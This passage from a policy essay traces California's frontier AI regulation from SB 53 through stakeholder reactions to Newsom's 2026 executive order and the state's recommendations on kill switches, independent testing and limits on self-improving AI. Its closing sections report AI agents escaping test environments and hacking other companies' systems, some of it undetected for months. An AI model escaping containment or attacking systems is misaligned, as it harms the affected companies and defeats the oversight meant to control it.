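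SB 53 relies on compute and revenue thresholds, both of which the working group distrusted. The compute threshold alone triggers the basic duties, contrary to the working group's advice, and the revenue threshold adds the heavier ones. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but not whether its models are dangerous.

Still, the combination is good for startups. Few will ever train a model large enough to be covered, and one that did would be exempt from the heavier duties until its revenue passed half a billion dollars. Companies that only build products on other developers' models have little to fear from the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a general argument for regulating models, since doing so puts the burden on developers and leaves users free to apply AI as they like. But Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies here, because a small but dangerous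 model would not be covered.

### Evidence since SB 53

Compliance costs are easy to exaggerate and hard to measure. Fortune reports that the startup PerceptIn went out of business after compliance cost it more than $344,000 per deployment, over twice its research and development costs. That is a serious burden, but SB 53 did not cause it, and one company's failure cannot show what a law for much larger developers will cost.

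SB 53's costs will recur. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that companies must update their safety frameworks annually as well as file the quarterly summaries. If a company with revenue of $500 million spent a hypothetical $2 million a year on this work, that would be 0.4 per cent of its revenue. A delay of a few weeks in releasing a model could easily cost it more, so an estimate that counted only staff and lawyers would miss the main way the law might slow innovation.

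Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) observe in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that companies have sometimes released new models late in those places or not at all. The UK is outside the EU's AI Act, so that law cannot be the whole explanation. SB 53 would be hard to study in the same way because companies are unlikely to withhold a model from the state where they are based.

Two assessments from late 2026 are favourable to the approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The endorsement is notable because the institute usually favours free markets. But Bailey argues that transparency suits AI better than prescriptive rules do, and it could be much less burdensome than those rules and still impose some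 burden.

The Carnegie study that Ziosi and twelve co-authors published in November reports "striking advances" in mathematics and coding in the year since SB 53 passed, so the law clearly did not stop frontier research. It is harder to tell whether the law slowed that research slightly, because nobody can observe the same year without it, and it had been in force for only ten months. Ziosi and colleagues also treat basic questions as unsettled, including which companies such laws should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. The answers will affect the cost of compliance. They also say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, which could make companies' disclosures more reliable but would add work for both the companies and the state.

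## How industry groups and safety advocates responded

Most public reaction to the working group's advice concerned the draft of 18 March 2025, which was open for comment until 8 April. Few people attacked the draft. It endorsed no particular bill, so people who had fought over SB 1047 six months earlier could all find something to like in it.

### Whether California needed new rules

Business groups liked the draft mainly for its restraint. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said the working group had taken great care to survey existing laws, which would help prevent duplicate rules. Although the association welcomed a report about transparency, CalMatters noted that it was also opposing a bill that would have made developers disclose the copyrighted material they train on.

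The Bay Area Council, a business association, had supported Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In *Newsom-Appointed Group Releases Draft Report on AI*, the council welcomed the draft but warned against "onerous and excessive regulations" that can hamper competitiveness and reduce investment. It did not say that any of the draft's recommendations would have these effects, and it gave no figures.

The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, questioned the need for new law more directly. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the group asked for an explanation of why existing laws were not enough, and said more rules would add to an already complex and fragmented system. It also objected to making developers supervise how other people use their models. Summarising a restaurant menu and summarising a patient's symptoms are the same technical task, but the second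 is far more dangerous. The alliance wanted each company to manage the risks it understands best, and thought making developers "micromanage" their customers would stifle innovation.

The menu example is a good argument against making developers police every use of a model, but a weak one against disclosure, because a hospital choosing a model needs to know how it performed in tests. In its response to the draft, Anthropic also pointed out a gap in existing law, which did not require frontier companies to have any safety policy, even one of their own choosing.

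The alliance also asked California to encourage open models, which it said would increase competition and give startups more to build on. It listed five open projects as examples, including models for computer code, chip manufacturing and drug research. The alliance calls these models "domain specific", so rules for frontier models would probably not affect them.

### What disclosure would cost

Anthropic's support strengthened the working group's argument that transparency would cost little, because Anthropic was one of the companies that would have to comply. It called transparency "low-cost, high-impact" when done thoughtfully, and said government could require it in "a light-touch way that does not impede innovation". Anthropic already published a policy on how it tests its models and when it strengthens security, as well as test results for each major release, so a legal duty would cost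 it little. Competitors that had not done this work would have to spend more, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to favour the duty.

ACT | The App Association, which represents small software companies, was more worried. In *Comments of ACT* (2025), it said the draft's focus on training data "may be excessive", because knowing what a model learned from does not guarantee that it will work well in a particular setting. It preferred that companies disclose performance results, and did not want rules to undercut trade secrets. It is reasonable to treat training data differently, since publishing its details could help a company's rivals more than publishing a safety policy would.

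Part of ACT's comment seems to have been about something else. The passage on training data refers to "the agency" and "medical product sponsors", although the working group was not an agency and its draft was not about medical products. ACT's members could also benefit from disclosure. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model needs to know what the model can and can't do, and ACT asked for developers' documentation on this. It also wanted prompt reporting of adverse events, as did the working group.

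The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, liked the draft but raised a more serious problem for the low-cost argument. It warned that vague rules lead to "transparency-washing", or token disclosures with no real cost to developers and no real accountability. The mild cigarette warning of 1966 had much the same weakness.

The center wanted developers to publish enough scientific detail for independent experts to repeat their tests, rather than just rate a model's risk as "low" or "medium". It also wanted them to explain how they decide that a model is safe to release. It suggested that they update their reports at regular intervals, because developers often improve a model through many small updates that may together change it considerably, even if none seems important enough to need a new report. Such reporting would be more useful than a short summary but would take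 more work.

The center also expected the cost of disclosure to rise. More capable models may earn more money, so delaying one to finish a report would cost more. They may also have more dangerous abilities, which companies will be reluctant to advertise. The center cited press reports that Google was releasing its Gemini models faster than the safety reports on them. The example suggests that even voluntary reports can get in the way of a fast release schedule, though Google may just have been careless.

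### Whether the draft asked for enough

Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told CalMatters that the draft mostly urged California to wait and see. He said it gave lawmakers little direction and could slow bills that dealt with known harms. He also said that if California did nothing, other states would set the terms of AI governance and California would "cede its leadership".

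Stein was only partly right about the draft, because the working group did argue against waiting for harm to occur. Koji Flynn-Do, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, praised the draft for recognising that the opportunity to regulate AI might soon pass, and thought there was "something for people on both sides". But the draft did give lawmakers little direction. It suggested that they consider whistleblower rules and evaluate whether they needed a system for reporting dangerous capabilities, which left the hard decisions to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, said the draft "seems like progress to me" but also wanted more specific proposals.

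Stein and the Bay Area Council both appealed to California's leadership, but the council meant the success of Californian companies, which it thought heavy regulation would endanger, while Stein meant the influence over AI policy that the state would lose by failing to regulate. California could have either kind of leadership without the other. The draft report linked the two in its line about a "trailblazing example", which began "Just as California's technology leads innovation", and this made it easy for both sides to claim the report's support.

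The draft proposed legal protection for independent researchers, but the Center for Democracy & Technology said it left out third-party testing before a model's release. The center asked the working group to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified evaluators early access. Such testing could find a dangerous flaw before the model reaches the public.

In LawAI's comments on the draft, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, writing in their own names, argued instead for legal liability. If "correctly scoped", they said, it is compatible with innovation and works well when risks are uncertain. Under liability, lawmakers don't have to decide in advance which safety measures a company should use. The company chooses them, and pays if it carelessly causes harm. Weil and Arnold also warned against safe harbours that would limit developers' liability, since nobody yet knows how large the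 risks are or which safeguards work.

Their argument depends heavily on which harms a rule covers. A rule covering only harms that the developer could have foreseen and prevented would deter developers less than the broad liability for misuse that Li had feared from SB 1047.

### Reading the final report

The final report also pleased people who wanted stronger rules. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called it a clear statement that strong regulation is "a foundation for, not an obstacle to, greater innovation" in its *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). This goes further than the working group did. In a passage the guide quotes, the group said technology can thrive under regulation "as long as" policy creates the right incentives, is prescriptive only for a particular reason, and does not impair the technology's beneficial uses.

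Steve Wimmer, a policy adviser at the coalition, said the "true test" would be turning the report into concrete policies. He wanted the state to require companies to disclose where their training data comes from, which was close to what ACT had considered excessive. Both groups could welcome the working group's approach because it had not settled how much companies should disclose.

### The fight over SB 53

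State Senator Scott Wiener had said the draft struck "a thoughtful balance" and that he might use some of its ideas in SB 53. The bill's main provisions at that point were protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that drew on the report and added the duties to publish safety information and report incidents. The US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI rules.

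Wiener's case that the bill would not hurt innovation was more practical than the working group's. He said companies could redact their publications to protect intellectual property, and the rules would apply only to a few well-resourced developers. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to testing their models and adopting safety protocols, so the bill would mostly require them to do what they had promised.

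CalCompute, the computing cluster to be housed at the University of California, was meant to promote innovation directly by giving startups and academic researchers free or cheap computing power. Li had argued that SB 1047 would hurt these groups. CalCompute could help them whether or not transparency slowed the largest companies, but its value would depend on how much the state spent on it.

On 8 September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53. It would have preferred a federal law but said powerful AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. It liked the bill's reliance on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047, and noted that several leading companies already published similar information while competing hard.

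Anthropic also said that, without a law, companies might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that transparency costs almost nothing, because companies would gain little competitive advantage by dropping something almost free. The warning makes more sense if a company that discloses alone helps its rivals, but then voluntary disclosure has a real cost.

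Other parts of the industry worked to weaken the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. The requirement to publish remained. This fits the working group's view that companies can accept disclosure, but it also suggests that they were more worried about rules that could make them change their products or pay for harm.

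Stein had feared that other states would legislate first, but California finished its law before New York did. New York and Illinois now have similar laws.

### From disclosure to control

Less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom decided it was not enough. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. One group of OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what OpenAI called a "warning shot". California's Attorney General later sued OpenAI over the breach, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

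Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He asked state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months and to consider four ideas in particular: placing independent evaluators inside the largest developers' labs, having outsiders verify companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model.

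The order noted that some of the hacking had gone undetected for months. Disclosure rules are little help in such cases because, as the working group had recognised, companies can disclose only what they know.

Newsom credited the working group's report and SB 53 in the order, and wrote that California's laws proved that innovation and growth are "fully compatible" with appropriate guardrails. SB 53 was too new to support so strong a claim. He also asked the agencies to study the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of the new ideas, but not what they would cost or whether they would slow research. The order did mention finding ways to share AI's economic benefits with workers, a subject the working group had left out.

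The order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, as noted in *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development and for third-party monitoring, and several other industry leaders had endorsed his call. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would commit to outside monitoring. Newsom had also signed SB 813 and a law creating a register of AI auditors, but neither required companies to use outside evaluators.

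The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They go further than SB 1047 in several respects. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them, and Newsweek also covers the new reporting deadlines.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Developers describe their approach but need not hire anyone | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
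| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 48 hours for most incidents, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement | Verified shutdown plans, and state power to order a shutdown |
| Limits on development or release | No release of unreasonably risky models | None | State power to cap AI that designs its own successors |

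Nick Maduros, who heads the state agency that prepared the recommendations, said California did not have to choose between safety and innovation because "they're two sides of the same coin". That is plausible for some of the proposals. Independent testing could make customers more willing to trust AI, and faster incident reports could help companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

The claim that safety rules need not reduce innovation is much less plausible for the cap on recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. This process could become one of the fastest ways to make progress in AI, and the cap would prevent companies from making full use of it. The state may be right that the danger justifies the loss, but it would be giving up some innovation for safety.

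Shutting down a widely used model could also interrupt the work of everyone who relies on it. An attorney quoted by Newsweek compared a kill switch to a fire extinguisher that a business keeps for emergencies, but an extinguisher doesn't close the business. The state proposes several layers of intervention instead of a single off switch, which could make a false alarm less damaging.

### Replies to the recommendations

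Safety advocates were delighted. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI said Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the proposals became law. His comment appears in *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise that the California Governor's office published the next day. The collection is not a fair sample of opinion, but some of the comments are useful because the supporters raised practical questions.

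Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the state's report "excellent" and said he had expected the section on kill switches to be silly but found it useful. He noted that the state had left it to the Legislature to decide who would choose and pay the independent evaluators. Evaluators may be reluctant to criticise developers who choose and pay them, but if the state pays, taxpayers will bear the expense. Andrew Freedman, another supporter of independent verification, expected disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs" but thought the state should go ahead quickly.

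AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, supported changing the definition of a large developer to include companies that invest heavily in AI research even if their revenue is low. This would close a gap left by SB 53's revenue threshold, but it would also subject some ambitious startups to the stricter duties earlier. The Governor's office went further in its announcement, describing baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would include the small companies that SB 53 deliberately excluded.

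Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the recommendations, defended them as good for the industry. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), he said California should govern AI to "build public trust and support responsible innovation". The working group had made nearly the same argument for transparency, but Reich applied it to much more demanding rules.

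A month before the recommendations came out, founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week were celebrating the White House's hands-off approach to AI, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Amodei, by contrast, called for a slowdown. Some of the companies most likely to face frontier rules had become more willing to accept outside checks than many entrepreneurs in the industry.

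Newsom can settle the matter only if he acts before leaving office in January. AVERI urged him to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers. His successor, Xavier Becerra, called the recommendations "a starting point" and said AI could do extraordinary things, "but only if people can trust it". He promised to work quickly with legislators on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.
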